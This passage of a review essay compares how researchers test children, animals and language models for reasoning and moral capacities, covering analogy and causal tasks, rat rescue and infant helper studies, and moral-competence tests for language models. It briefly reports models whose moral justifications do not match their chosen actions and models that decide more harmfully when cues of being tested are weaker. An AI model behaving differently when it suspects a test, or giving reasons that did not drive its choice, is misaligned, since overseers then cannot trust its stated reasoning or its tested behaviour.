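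Separating the steps let the researchers locate some of the failures. The models often chose the wrong picture even when told the correct rule for number, rotation or reflection, so failing to identify the rule cannot be the only problem. They could also have misread the pictures, which would make vision an auxiliary demand.

The pattern of errors was more humanlike than the totals. In general, o1 made more errors on the items where children also made more errors and adults took longer. Yiu and colleagues point out that this does not mean o1 and children work in the same way. Some changes may be harder to process for any system comparing two pictures.

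The researchers also ran the test without the questions about what had changed, to see whether those questions affected the final choice. Another group of 20 children did worse without them, while adults were just as accurate but slower. With the questions, o1 did better on rotation, worse on reflection and the same on number. The children's advantage in the main study therefore depended partly on help from the questions. The study used the December 2024 version of o1, so the scores may not apply to later models.

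### Exploring an unfamiliar machine

Children can also show what they understand by what they choose to try. A *blicket detector* is a box that lights up when a child places the right blocks, called blickets, on it. The machine and the word are both new to children, so they cannot rely on what they have heard before. Some detectors light up for any single blicket and others need two together, so children have to discover which rule applies as well as which blocks are blickets.

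In *Learning Causal Overhypotheses through Exploration in Children and Computational Models* (Kosoy, Liu and colleagues, 2022), 85 children aged four and five explored a virtual detector with three blocks. About half had watched demonstrations of both rules, and the others had watched demonstrations that left the rule unclear. On average, the children made the detector light up within half a minute but kept experimenting for about three minutes. Of those who had seen both rules, 71% ran enough tests to make it possible to work out which blocks were blickets, compared with 32% of the others. The children's answers were better than guessing but far from perfect.

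The researchers compared the children with programs that chose the most informative tests. The programs were more efficient, needing no more than four tests on average, while the children averaged between 9 and 15, depending on the condition. But about two-thirds of the children tried the same blocks in a different order, and many repeated a test, as if order might matter or the machine might be unreliable. The programs' designers had given them only eleven ways the machine could work, and none of these included either possibility.

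Kosoy and colleagues conclude that the children were testing a wider range of ideas. If so, scoring them by their distance from the ideal program penalises them for considering ideas the designers had ruled out. The evidence is not decisive, since the children may also have been playing or have forgotten what they had tried. Children who had seen both rules had less reason to test the order of the blocks, yet they tested it as often as the others.

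Kosoy, Chan and colleagues (2022) trained reinforcement-learning agents on the same kind of detector in a companion study, *Towards Understanding How Machines Can Learn Causal Overhypotheses*. They made the task easier by giving the agents symbols instead of pictures and testing the machine automatically after every action. Some agents practised for as many as 3 million steps. When tested on arrangements kept out of training, the agents could quickly tell whether a machine needed one blicket or two, but not which blocks were blickets.

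The researchers admit that the handful of possible arrangements may have been too few for the agents to learn a general method. The agents also began with no experience, while a four-year-old has had years of pressing buttons and stacking blocks. The result shows that children need far less practice with this machine than the agents do, but not how much of that advantage comes from a better way of learning.

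Language models are trained on a great deal of text about machines and causes. In the preprint *Imitation versus Innovation* (2023), Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik report that several models struggled to work out the causes from written descriptions of tests that children had run. Later results suggest a more specific weakness. According to *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (2026), a 2025 study found that language-model agents reliably learnt that one blicket was enough but failed when the machine needed two. The paper also cites a study by Dhole (2026), in which small language models improved with size but were still far from revising their ideas flexibly.

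Adults have the same bias towards single causes, and earlier experiments found that young children were better than adults at learning that a machine needs two causes. Like adults, the language models did worse than children on this task. Converting their scores into a mental age would therefore make the models younger than the children, even though they answered more like adults.

### New uses for familiar objects

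*Transmission Versus Truth, Imitation Versus Innovation* (Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik, 2023) argues that language models are less like individual minds than like writing, print or libraries, which pass on what people already know. If so, models should be good at reproducing familiar associations and worse at finding new uses for things. The researchers tested this with 42 children aged three to seven and 30 adults. One problem was to draw a circle without a compass, using a ruler, a round-bottomed teapot or a stove. Participants also had to say which of the three objects went best with a compass. The expected answers were the teapot for drawing the circle and the ruler for going with the compass.

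| Subject | Which object goes with the tool? | Which object would do the job? |
|---|---|---|
| Children | 88.4% | 85.2% |
| Adults | 84.9% | 95.7% |
| GPT-4 | 83.3% | 75.9% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 73.1% | 58.9% |
| Claude (2023) | 69.9% | 58.2% |
| FLAN-T5 | 74.8% | 45.7% |
| text-davinci-003 | 59.9% | 8.9% |

Random choice would give 33%. In the last row, text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model, scored much lower than that on the second question. A subject that merely lacked the ability would have guessed and got about a third right, so this model must have consistently favored a wrong answer. The researchers report that the models' typical error was to choose the associated object, such as the ruler.

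The evidence about GPT-4 is much weaker. Gjerde, Cheung and Lagnado (2025), in *Reasoning about Affordances*, point out that GPT-4 scored 9.3 points below the children, who scored 10.5 points below the adults. Nobody concluded from the children's score that they struggle with tool innovation.

Gjerde and colleagues then wrote 20 new problems with four options each, two of which were objects associated with the missing tool. They gave these to 100 adults and to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. When GPT-4o had to name an object immediately, it did significantly worse than people. When the researchers told it to evaluate each object before choosing, it scored 85%, less than a percentage point below people. In a second experiment with 296 adults, it scored 86.0% with this instruction and people scored 88.2%, again not a significant difference.

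This largely removes the original gap between GPT-4-class models and adults. The researchers did not give the new problems to children, so the results do not show how children would compare. They also found that the format could matter more than the problem. When pictures of the objects replaced their names, people and GPT-4o did about as well as before, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 75.3% to 47.3%. Testing Claude only with pictures might have suggested that it could not think of new uses for objects.

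GPT-4o's total also doesn't show how differently it and people answered one problem, in which the subject has to cut a cucumber into cubes without a knife. The intended answer is a ruler, which is thin and hard enough to cut soft food. People chose the ruler 80% of the time, but GPT-4o did very poorly and usually chose a peeler. Gjerde and colleagues suggest that one may need to have handled such objects to know that a ruler would work. But a peeler has a blade, so GPT-4o's choice is not absurd, and it counts as an error only because the researchers decided in advance that the ruler was right.

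## Testing for moral capacities in animals and children

Rats and infants cannot explain why they helped someone, so researchers break morality into parts that show in behaviour and test each part separately. The table lists five parts, the behaviour that counts as evidence for each, and the non-moral explanations that the experimenter has to rule out.

| Part of morality | Behaviour that counts | Non-moral explanations to exclude |
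|---|---|---|
| Responding to distress | Relieving another's distress, but not acting when there is none | Wanting company, or stopping an unpleasant noise or smell |
| Helping at a cost | Helping someone reach a goal while giving something up | Hope of a reward, habit, or enjoyment of the activity |
| Reacting to unequal treatment | Refusing a reward because someone else gets a better one | Frustration at seeing better food and not getting it |
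| Judging third parties | Preferring someone who helped a stranger to someone who hindered one | Liking a movement or sound that went with the helper |
| Following or enforcing norms | Keeping a rule when breaking it would pay, or punishing someone who wronged a third party | Habit, fear of punishment, or revenge |

A subject may have one of these capacities without the others. For instance, an animal could resent getting a smaller reward without caring about anyone else.

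### Responding to distress

In *Empathy and Pro-Social Behavior in Rats* (2011), Inbal Ben-Ami Bartal, Jean Decety and Peggy Mason locked a rat in a narrow tube and left its cagemate free in the surrounding arena. Only the free rat could open the tube, and nobody had taught it how. Over twelve sessions, 23 of 30 rats learnt to open the tube, compared with 5 of 40 when it was empty or held a toy. When the researchers added a second tube containing five chocolate chips, the free rats opened both tubes about equally fast and left an average of 1.5 chips for their cagemates.

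*Animal empathy reconsidered* adapts this experiment into a test case in which a hungry rat frees her cagemate before going for the chocolate, then shares it. The question is whether she feels empathy or only wants company. The rescue alone cannot settle this. The free rats in the experiment dug at the tube and bit it, and *O Sister, Where Art Thou?* points out that ants do much the same when rescuing a trapped ant.

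Alan Silberberg and colleagues argued in 2014 that the rats that freed trapped companions wanted social contact. Bartal and colleagues had tried to rule this out by releasing the trapped rat into a separate arena, where the two could not meet, and the free rats still opened the door. But they may have done so out of habit. *Are There Multiple Motivators for Helping Behavior in Rats?* reports that rats that have repeatedly freed a companion keep opening the box when it is empty. Blystad, Andersen and Johansen (2019), in *Female rats release a trapped cagemate following shaping of the door opening*, therefore trained rats to open the door beforehand and also tested them with an empty tube. The rats opened the tube more often and sooner when it held a cagemate. The cagemate clearly mattered to them, but they may still have wanted its company.

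Bartal's group offered better evidence against that explanation in *Anxiolytic Treatment Impairs Helping Behavior in Rats*. Rats given midazolam, a drug that reduces anxiety, still opened a tube to get chocolate but not to free a cagemate. The paper also describes an experiment in which rats opened a door for a soaked rat in a pool, but left it shut when the pool was dry. The pool experiment is more convincing because a drug that calms a rat might also make it less interested in company, whereas draining the pool removes the cause of distress but leaves the companion there.

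It is also unclear whether the tube distresses the animal inside. In *No evidence tube entrapment distresses rodents in typical empathy tests*, Nugroho, Kusrohmaniah and colleagues (2024) locked hamsters in a tube for 15 minutes at a time. Afterwards the hamsters still spent more time near the tube than expected by chance, and they continued to enter it. This weakens the assumption that a trapped rodent needs rescuing, but the result may not hold for rats, and an animal may like a tube it can leave yet still be distressed when locked in. The doubt does not affect the pool experiment, where water caused the distress.

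*Does Sympathy Motivate Prosocial Behaviour in Great Apes?* distinguishes empathy, feeling *with* someone, from sympathy, feeling *for* someone and being concerned about them. A rat upset by another's squeals could open the door just to end its own discomfort, without feeling sympathy. An experimenter could test this by giving the rat an easy way to escape the noise. If it usually left, relief would be the better explanation.

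The ape study tested for sympathy by checking whether chimpanzees, bonobos, gorillas and orangutans helped another ape more after a person had stolen that ape's food than when no theft had occurred. Only one group of orangutans did. The other apes may have felt sympathy without showing it in this task, but the result is a reason not to infer concern from helping alone.

### Helping at a cost

Felix Warneken and Michael Tomasello tested 24 children aged 18 months in *Altruistic Helping in Human Infants and Young Chimpanzees* (2006). In each of ten tasks, an adult had a problem, such as dropping a clothes peg out of reach or bumping into a closed cabinet with his arms full. In the control versions he had no such problem. For instance, he threw the peg down on purpose. Twenty-two of the children helped at least once, and in most tasks they acted more often when the adult needed help. If they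 had simply enjoyed fetching things, they would have fetched the peg equally often in both versions.

The researchers gave similar tasks to three young chimpanzees raised by people. The chimpanzees helped when the adult was reaching for something, but not reliably in the other tasks. Those harder tasks have an auxiliary demand, understanding what the adult is trying to do, which the chimpanzees may not have met. Three animals are also too few to represent a species, so the much larger 2007 study by Warneken and colleagues is stronger evidence.

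The chimpanzees may have learned to fetch from living with people. *Empirical challenges from the comparative and developmental literature to the Shared Intentionality* argues against this on the grounds that wild-born chimpanzees help as well as human-raised ones. This is only a partial answer, because the wild-born apes in the 2007 study lived in a sanctuary, where people looked after them.

Helping demanded fairly little of the subjects in these studies. Warneken and colleagues made the subjects go to some trouble to reach the object in their second experiment, and both children and chimpanzees still helped. Giving up a reward is a harder test. Nielsen, Gigante and Collier-Baker (2014), in *Direct cost does not impact on young children’s spontaneous helping behavior*, let 45 four-year-olds help an adult get a reward out of a box. They told some of the children that they would lose the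 reward by helping, told others that they would earn it, and told the rest nothing about the effect. The children who expected to lose the reward were no less likely to help. This is consistent with altruism, but each condition had so few children that the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. Four-year-olds may also help because an adult seems to expect it.

### Reacting to unequal treatment

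Inequity aversion is resistance to unequal outcomes. *Inequity aversion in dogs* distinguishes a disadvantageous form, objecting to getting less than someone else, from an advantageous form, objecting to getting more. The advantageous form is better evidence of a concern for fairness because the subject objects at its own expense. Researchers have rarely seen it in animals, although one study reported it in chimpanzees.

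Sarah Brosnan and Frans de Waal reported disadvantageous inequity aversion, a negative reaction to receiving less than a partner, in a study of five female capuchin monkeys, *Monkeys Reject Unequal Pay* (2003). Two monkeys in neighbouring cages each handed a token to an experimenter for food. When both received cucumber, they nearly always made the exchange. When one received a grape, which monkeys like better, the other often refused to hand over her token or rejected the cucumber. *Social and Non-social Mechanisms of Inequity Aversion in Non-human Animals* lists later reports of similar behaviour in capuchins, macaques, chimpanzees, cotton-top tamarins and dogs.

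Refusing the cucumber is an odd way to object to inequality, because it leaves the monkey with even less than her neighbour, who keeps the grape. *Kea show no evidence of inequity aversion* defines inequity aversion as a willingness to give up material gains for greater equality, and the refusal doesn't meet that definition. She might be protesting, as people sometimes do when they turn down an insulting offer, but she might also be frustrated. An animal that sees a grape and gets cucumber may reject it whether or not another animal gets the grape.

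The obvious control is to show the better food without giving it to anyone. *Social Influences on Inequity Aversion in Children* did this with rewards for children aged four to nine. The children often turned down a small reward when a larger one was visible, even if no other child would receive it, but they did so more often when another child would. They turned down the larger reward almost exclusively when another child was there to get the smaller one. Their reaction to getting less was therefore partly frustration and partly social. Adults show a similar mixture, rejecting unequal offers more often from a person than from a computer, but still rejecting many from the computer.

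The later evidence from animals is mostly negative. Neither kea nor the species tested in *Parrots do not show inequity aversion* reacted to unequal rewards. These results are weak evidence about capuchins because, according to the parrot study, nobody knows whether many species cooperate with enough different partners to benefit from inequity aversion. Ritov, Völter and colleagues (2024) present a stronger challenge in *No evidence for inequity aversion in non-human animals*. They pooled 60,430 observations of 18 species from 23 studies in which animals could accept or reject a reward, and found no evidence of inequity aversion.

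The meta-analysis should carry more weight than a study of five monkeys. It leaves open whether animals would object to inequality in a different kind of task, such as one where refusing a reward also took away the partner's. Until someone finds such an effect, the capuchins' refusals are poor evidence of a sense of fairness.

### Judging third parties

In *Social Evaluation by Preverbal Infants* (2007), Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom tested whether infants can judge third parties, that is, individuals who have done nothing to them. Infants watched a wooden circle with large plastic eyes, the Climber, go up a gentle slope and then fail twice to get up a steeper one. On its third attempt, either a Helper pushed it to the top from below or a Hinderer pushed it down from above. The infants watched these events until their attention dropped, and then an experimenter offered them the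 two characters. Fourteen of the 16 ten-month-olds and all 12 six-month-olds reached for the Helper.

Hamlin and colleagues tested whether the infants had simply liked upward movement. They used a circle that had no eyes and never moved by itself, which one character pushed up the hill and another pushed down. Infants then chose the two characters equally often, which seemed to exclude a preference for upward movement. The researchers suggested that the capacity to evaluate others is universal and unlearned.

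But in the original show, the Climber also bounced up and down after reaching the top, as if pleased. The lifeless circle in the control did not move by itself, so it did not bounce. The infants could have chosen the Helper for moral reasons or because they associated it with an entertaining movement, and the control's results are consistent with both explanations.

In *Social Evaluation or Simple Association?* (2012), Scarf, Imuta and colleagues tested how the Climber's bouncing affected the choices of 48 ten-month-olds, in three groups of 16. When the Climber bounced only after being helped, 12 of the 16 infants chose the Helper. When it bounced only after being hindered, 12 of the 16 chose the Hinderer. When it bounced both times, the infants split evenly. In a separate test with no bouncing, 7 of 8 infants preferred a neutral character to the Helper. Scarf and colleagues concluded that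 infants like bouncing and dislike collisions, which both the Helper and the Hinderer have with the Climber.

The individual results from Scarf and colleagues are less secure than they look because they rely on one-sided significance tests, which count only results in the predicted direction. In a two-sided test, 12 out of 16 infants choosing the Helper would miss the usual threshold for significance. The contrast between the groups is more persuasive. Twelve infants chose the Helper when the bounce happened at the top of the hill, but only four did when it happened at the bottom.

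Hamlin (2015) replied in *The case for social evaluation in preverbal infants* that Scarf and colleagues had changed more than the bouncing. In her version, the Climber's eyes pointed uphill throughout. In theirs, the pupils were loose and often fell so that the Climber looked downhill. Their Climber also moved at a steady speed instead of slowing as it struggled upwards, and it started down before the Hinderer touched it. An infant who could not tell that the Climber wanted to reach the top had no reason to see the push as help.

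In one experiment, she showed each group's videos to 24 infants aged 6 to 11 months. With her own videos, 20 chose the Helper. With the videos of Scarf and colleagues, only 9 did, although the Climber bounced at the top in both. In another experiment, run at the same time, she used new videos that varied the Climber's eyes and bouncing separately. When its eyes pointed uphill and it did not bounce, 19 of 25 infants chose the Helper. When its pupils were loose and it bounced, 12 of 25 chose the Helper.

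These results count against bouncing as the explanation, because infants preferred the Helper only when the videos had no bouncing. They also fit the idea that infants need to see a goal before they can judge who helped. One weakness is that infants watched for longer when the videos had no bouncing, so they may have found those videos more engaging. However, how long an infant watched did not predict which character it chose.

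| Experiment | What the infants saw | Infants who chose the Helper |
|---|---|---|
| Hamlin, Wynn and Bloom, 2007 | Eyes uphill, bounce at the top | 26 of 28 |
| Scarf and colleagues | Loose pupils, bounce at the top | 12 of 16 |
| | Loose pupils, bounce at the bottom | 4 of 16 |
| | Loose pupils, bounce at both | 8 of 16 |
| Hamlin, 2015 | Original videos | 20 of 24 |
| | Videos of Scarf and colleagues | 9 of 24 |
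| | Eyes uphill, no bounce | 19 of 25 |
| | Loose pupils, bounce at the top | 12 of 25 |

By this point, other laboratories were having trouble finding the preference that both sides were trying to explain. Salvadori, Blazsekova and colleagues (2015), in *Probing the Strength of Infants' Preference for Helpers over Hinderers*, tried twice to replicate a version in which a puppet struggles to open a box. In the original, 75% of nine-month-olds had chosen the Helper, but neither attempt reproduced the preference. Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone (2020), in *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?*, repeated the hill version with detailed advice from Hamlin, and 16 of 32 infants chose the Helper.

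The largest test, *Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers*, was run by Kelsey Lucca and colleagues, including Hamlin, in 37 laboratories on five continents. They tested 1,018 infants and included 567, aged five and a half to ten and a half months, in the analysis. In the social condition, 49.34% chose the Helper. In the condition with a lifeless object, 55.85% chose the character that pushed it up. The two figures did not differ reliably from 50% or from each other. A 2025 correction to the paper changed the description of one statistical analysis but none of the conclusions.

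The study tested hundreds of infants, so it would almost certainly have detected a preference close to the 75% to 100% found in the earlier experiments. The preference in the hill test is therefore much weaker than Hamlin and colleagues first estimated, appears later, or does not exist. This also changes the significance of the dispute about bouncing, because controls can explain what causes an effect only if the effect exists, and groups of 12 to 25 infants were too small to establish that.

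The null result does not show that infants never judge third parties. *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers But Do Not Reliably Evaluate Inconsistent* found that 11-month-olds looked longer at a helper in a different scenario, involving a ball. The paper suggests that the ball scenario may produce a larger effect than the hill, and that looking may be a more sensitive measure than a single reach. Both suggestions are testable, and a large study measuring looking in the ball scenario would be a fair next step. Anyone who instead attributes the null result to the 37 laboratories' procedure has to identify the flaw and show that fixing it restores the preference.

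### Following and enforcing norms

A dog that stays off the sofa may be following a norm, or it may have learnt that people shout when it gets on. To separate these explanations, an experimenter has to give the dog a reason to break the rule and remove any chance of punishment. Even then, a well-trained habit may last for a while, so applying a rule to others is stronger evidence that a subject is following a norm.

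Punishing someone for wronging a third party is useful evidence of moral capacity because personal revenge is a less likely motive. In *No Third-Party Punishment in Chimpanzees* (2012), Katrin Riedl and colleagues let chimpanzees collapse a platform so that a thief lost the food it had stolen. The chimpanzees punished thieves that had taken their own food, but not those that had taken another chimpanzee's. They could evidently use the apparatus, so they most likely cared about their own losses and not about theft in general.

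Hamlin describes a 2011 experiment in which toddlers directed kind acts towards puppets that had helped and unkind acts, such as taking a treat away, towards puppets that had hindered. This resembles enforcement more than reaching for a toy does, but it need not be punishment, because a toddler who has to take a treat from a puppet may choose the one she likes less.

The rat evidence is harder to interpret. *Third-party punishment-like behavior in a rat model* uses "punishment-like" for behaviour that resembles punishment, which leaves the motive open. The researchers also tested whether empathy could explain the rats' social behaviour, by giving them five minutes to free an unfamiliar rat from a box. None did so in that time, though one succeeded within six minutes. Bartal's rats had twelve sessions with a cagemate, a much easier test, so this result does not contradict the earlier ones.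 But it gives no reason to think that empathy lay behind the punishment-like behaviour.

### Rowlands: acting for moral reasons without reflection

Even if experimenters proved that a rat frees its cagemate because the cagemate is suffering, philosophers would still disagree about whether the rat had acted morally.

Mark Rowlands argues in *Can Animals Be Moral?* (2012) that animals can be *moral subjects*, meaning individuals that act, at least sometimes, for moral reasons. He adds this category to those of moral agent and moral patient, so an animal can be a moral subject without being an agent whom anyone could blame.

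His argument starts from emotions such as compassion, which is about another's suffering and presents that suffering as bad. An animal can feel compassion without thinking "this suffering is bad." The emotion only has to *track* that truth, which means roughly that it arises because of the suffering and is appropriate to it. An animal that helps out of compassion is then acting for a moral reason, even though it can't state or examine that reason.

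The best reply to Rowlands is that tracking something isn't enough for having a reason. A smoke alarm tracks fire, but we don't say that it has a reason to ring. Rowlands can answer that an alarm feels nothing, whereas the animal is moved by an emotion. But emotions need correcting. Compassion for a hungry cub might lead an animal to take food from another cub that needs it more. A person could notice the problem and resist the feeling. If the animal cannot, the critic says, it may be kind, but its kindness isn't governed by any standard of right and wrong.

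Rowlands disputes the idea that reflection would give the animal this control. He argues that if an animal is at the mercy of its motives, a person is equally at the mercy of her thoughts about her motives, because those thoughts also have causes she did not choose. This argument makes reflection look less special, but it does not show that reflection makes no difference, since someone who can compare two motives can correct mistakes in a way that an animal without this ability cannot.

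### Korsgaard: assessing one's own motives

Christine Korsgaard defends the stricter view in *Morality and the Distinctiveness of Human Action* (2006). She accepts that animals act for purposes and can be affectionate or brave. In her view, they lack the ability to step back from a purpose and ask whether they ought to pursue it. A person can want revenge, recognise that she wants it, judge that this is a bad reason to act, and refrain. Korsgaard calls this capacity *normative self-government* and regards it as the essence of morality. She doesn't conclude that animals matter less, and has argued elsewhere that people have duties to them.

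Korsgaard has a good answer to the objection that people often do good without assessing their motives. Someone who sees a child fall into a pond may jump in without pausing to examine her motives, and it would be strange to say that her act was therefore not moral. Korsgaard requires only that the rescuer could assess her motive and would stop if she found it wrong.

A stronger reply is that Korsgaard has described what makes someone responsible, not what makes a motive moral. We excuse a two-year-old for biting because she cannot yet govern herself. But when the same child brings her own blanket to a crying friend, it seems natural to say that she did it for the friend's sake and that this was a good reason. If that is right, moral motivation can come before self-government, both in a child's life and in evolution. Korsgaard could still insist that the child's kindness is only the raw material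 of morality. Experiments will not settle that dispute, because it is partly about how to use the word "moral".

### What would count as evidence for each

By Rowlands's criterion, the experiments in this section can provide direct evidence of moral capacities. The relevant evidence is help that is given only while the other needs it. The pool experiment comes close to showing this, because the rats opened the door for a soaked companion but not for a dry one. The midazolam result adds support by suggesting that an emotion caused the rescue. The same standard applies to toddlers, and their different responses to a dropped peg and a discarded one are good evidence that they respond to the adult's need. These results do not yet rule out a wish to end one's own discomfort or a simple liking for finishing what others have started. Like Rowlands's criterion, the definition of moral competence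 that researchers use for language models does not require reflection.

On Korsgaard's criterion, hardly any of this counts as evidence of moral capacity. A rat could repeatedly free its cagemates without considering whether its motive was good. Self-control isn't sufficient either, because a chimpanzee that leaves a small piece of food alone to get a larger one later may only be following the stronger of two desires. The subject would have to give up something it wants because it has judged its motive to be wrong, and it is hard to see how an animal without language could show this.

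Children can eventually assess moral reasons. Suppose a child wants to let her friend win a game by cheating but refuses because it would be unfair to the others. If she also refuses when the cheating would benefit her, and changes her mind when she learns that everyone agreed to a new rule allowing it, she is probably assessing reasons rather than just repeating what her parents told her. This test depends heavily on talking to her, so failing it at eighteen months shows little about whether the capacity is already developing.

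## Testing moral judgement in language models

Unlike infants and rats, a language model can offer reasons for what it does. It can explain at length why a doctor should not lie to a patient, but it learnt from text that contains many such explanations, and the one it gives may have had no influence on its advice.

People often find language models' moral explanations convincing. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, people rated a language model's moral evaluations more highly than those of other people. The gap was larger for acts that directly harmed someone than for breaches of social convention, perhaps because the model gave more impartial and nuanced justifications.

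*Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) gives a reason to discount such ratings. The researchers collected moral justifications from 13 models and sorted them by stage of moral development. Models of every size mostly used the language of the two highest stages, in which people appeal to general principles. This is roughly the reverse of the pattern in humans. Some models also gave justifications that did not match the actions they chose. The researchers suspect that alignment training taught the models to sound morally mature, but say they are inferring this from a correlation. The mismatch is the more serious finding because an argument for one action cannot be what led a model to choose another, whereas a small model that uses the language of principles might really reason from them.

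### Haas and colleagues' tests for competence

When someone has given sound moral advice for years, we usually infer that she understands something about morality. Freire and colleagues point out that this inference is unsafe for language models. In their *Nature* roadmap, Julia Haas and colleagues, from Google DeepMind and several universities, describe three difficulties in distinguishing moral competence from mere moral performance, that is, in finding out whether a model gives acceptable answers because of the morally relevant considerations.

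A model may imitate moral reasoning from its training data without doing any, which the philosopher Joshua May and his co-authors call the *facsimile problem*. May told UAB Reporter (2026) that models have in effect memorised the moral tests experts devised for people, as well as the commentary on them. The group therefore wants testers to write unfamiliar cases that misleadingly resemble familiar ones. *Google proposes a new method to test whether AI understands ethics* describes one of their examples, in which a father donates sperm to help his son have a child. The son would raise the child but also be its half-brother, so the story looks like one about incest. But no blood relatives have conceived a child together, so the usual objections to incest don't apply. A model that condemns the arrangement as incest has probably reacted to the superficial resemblance. Testers will need a steady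 supply of new cases, since the old ones may end up in training data.

*Moral multidimensionality* is the difficulty that a moral judgement depends on many considerations, mixed with details that have no moral significance. Haas and colleagues propose testing whether a model responds to the right details by swapping them in and out of a scenario. Suppose a woman asks whether she may lie to her husband about her plans for Monday evening. The lie becomes much easier to defend if she is planning a surprise party for him, but moving the plans to Tuesday makes no moral difference. A model that condemns every lie will fail when the party is added, and a model that reacts to any new detail will fail when the day changes. Surprise parties are so common in discussions of lying that a real test would need a less familiar example.

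The remaining difficulty is pluralism, which May explains differently from Freire and colleagues. May says that moral standards vary between cultures and areas of life, so the world may need a set of culturally specific tests. On this account, the problem is deciding which answers to accept. Freire and colleagues emphasise that a single model can answer from several incompatible moral perspectives and may have no stable standpoint of its own. A model might reason competently as a utilitarian in one conversation and as a Kantian in the next, which raises the question of whether there is one subject to test.

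Pluralism also complicates tests that swap details, because people disagree about which details matter. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) varies the consequences of breaking a rule, how vividly the story describes someone's suffering, and how close the people in it are to each other. Nobody thinks the day of the week affects whether a lie is wrong, but many people think they may break a rule for a brother that they should not break for a stranger. Others regard this as favouritism. If a model is more lenient when the rule is broken for a brother, the experimenter must choose a moral standard before counting this as a success or a failure.

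Another approach is to question the model's argument. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) proposes challenging each step, on the theory that a model merely imitating reasoning should be unable to defend its specific inferences. This is a harder test than asking for an explanation, but training data contains many arguments as well as explanations, so a model might skilfully defend a position it did not reach through that argument. Changing the facts is more informative, because the experimenter can then see whether the judgement itself changes.

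### Relevant facts among irrelevant ones

*Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, 2026) surveyed 69 papers that evaluated the ethical competence of language models and found that the vast majority used scenarios that highlight the morally relevant facts. These scenarios leave out irrelevant details, use words like "steal" and "save", and end by asking what someone should do, so the model does not have to look for the relevant facts itself.

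Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, measured how much this helps. They also objected to scoring models by how well they predict people's verdicts, which is close to what CogGym does with its moral items. A system that predicted people's answers to arithmetic questions perfectly would reproduce their mistakes, and nobody would call it good at arithmetic. So Kilov and colleagues divided moral reasoning into five tasks:

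- identifying the morally relevant features of a situation
- deciding how important each one is
- explaining why it matters
- combining these reasons into an overall judgement
- saying what further information would help

In their first experiment, six models and 22 members of the public answered these questions about 12 scenarios from earlier studies. The researchers kept the best human answer to each scenario and the first answer from each model. Another 590 people then chose the better answer in each pair they were shown, judging each task separately. No model's answers did significantly worse than the human answers on any task, and GPT-4o's did significantly better on four of the five.

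For the second experiment, the researchers took 12 scenarios from an unpublished collection of true-to-life stories, removed the morally loaded language and mixed the relevant facts with irrelevant ones. They also added answers by professional moral philosophers and recruited 586 new raters. The table shows how often raters would prefer each model's answer to the non-expert's on the first task, which was to identify the relevant features. The percentages are converted from the coefficients Kilov and colleagues report, and a dash means the difference from the non-expert was not significant.

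| Model | Published scenarios | New scenarios with irrelevant details |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | – |
| o1 | 56% | – |
| DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 47% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53% | 41% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | – | 45% |
| Llama 3.3 | – | – |

Claude and Gemini also did significantly worse than the non-experts at weighing the features. No model differed significantly from the non-experts in explaining why the features mattered or in reaching a clear conclusion. The models thus seem to have had more trouble noticing what mattered than reasoning about it.

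The experiments do not show why the models lost their lead, because the new scenarios both contained irrelevant details and were unpublished, so they could not have been in any model's training data. Researchers could separate these explanations by writing each new scenario with and without the irrelevant details. Kilov and colleagues also used GPT-4o to rewrite the stories, which may have favoured that model. It was among the models that did not fall behind.

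The philosophers did no better than the other people on any task. Perhaps training in philosophy does not help with everyday dilemmas, or perhaps members of the public cannot recognise when it does. On average, 73% of the raters agreed on which of two answers was better, compared with a little over 60% if they had chosen at random. The effects are real but modest, and the models date from 2024 and early 2025. The lasting lesson is that a good score on tidy scenarios is weak evidence that a model will identify what matters in an untidy one.

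### Details that should make no difference

If a model's moral judgement depends on the relevant considerations, irrelevant details should not change it. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) tests this with 60 pieces of text and images with an emotional tone but no bearing on the moral question. Adding them shifted the models' judgements by more than 30%, and negative ones were especially likely to produce immoral choices. The researchers conclude that models may not have stable values and compare this to the view in psychology that people's conduct depends more on their situation than on their character.

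If the same distractors moved people by 30%, then either people would lack moral competence or competence would have to allow for some interference. A bias counts more heavily against a model if it is larger than the same bias in people. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (Zhu and Lazar, 2026) cites evidence of this kind from Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder, who reported in 2025 that language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decisions.

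A model can also respond to signs that it is being tested. Shafiei, Li and Tsvetkov (2026), in *Moral Safety in LLMs*, kept the dilemma and the person's demographic group the same, but either named the group or left the model to infer it. Models made harmful decisions 4.4 percentage points more often when the group was not named. The gap remained when they inferred the group correctly, so it was not simply due to their failing to identify it. The effect is small, but it changed which models ranked as safest. The result also suggests that naming the group prompts a model to be fair, much as a loaded word signals that something moral is at stake.

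Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, varied relevant and irrelevant details in the same experiment. They gave nine models three jobs in which they had to act, not just offer an opinion. In one, the model monitors an industrial site and detects a chemical leak. An engineer asks it to intervene, but its instructions are to wait for legal review. In another, it decides whether to recommend a more expensive plan to a confused elderly customer who has already refused one because of the cost. In the third, a customer of a financial service asks about its data policy, and the model either answers directly or gives a link to the policy, which is the response recommended in its instructions.

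Each scenario had five levels of stakes. The leak, for example, ranged from a contained breach to the poisoning of a nature reserve and a nearby school. The researchers wrote five paraphrases for each level, keeping all the numbers and morally relevant facts, and ran each one 100 times. They tested whether the model's choices changed sensibly with the stakes and stayed the same across paraphrases, without marking either choice as correct.

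The score for response to stakes is the size of the net change in a model's choices, from the lowest level to the highest, divided by the sum of the sizes of the changes between neighbouring levels. If a model intervenes in 20% of runs at the first level, 60% at the second and 40% at the third, the net change is 20 points and the sum is 60, so the score is one third. A steady rise, a steady fall or no change scores 1. After an allowance for random variation, 22 of the 27 combinations of model and scenario scored at least 0.9. Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended the expensive plan in 96% of runs when it cost slightly more, and in 2% when it would have taken half the customer's pension.

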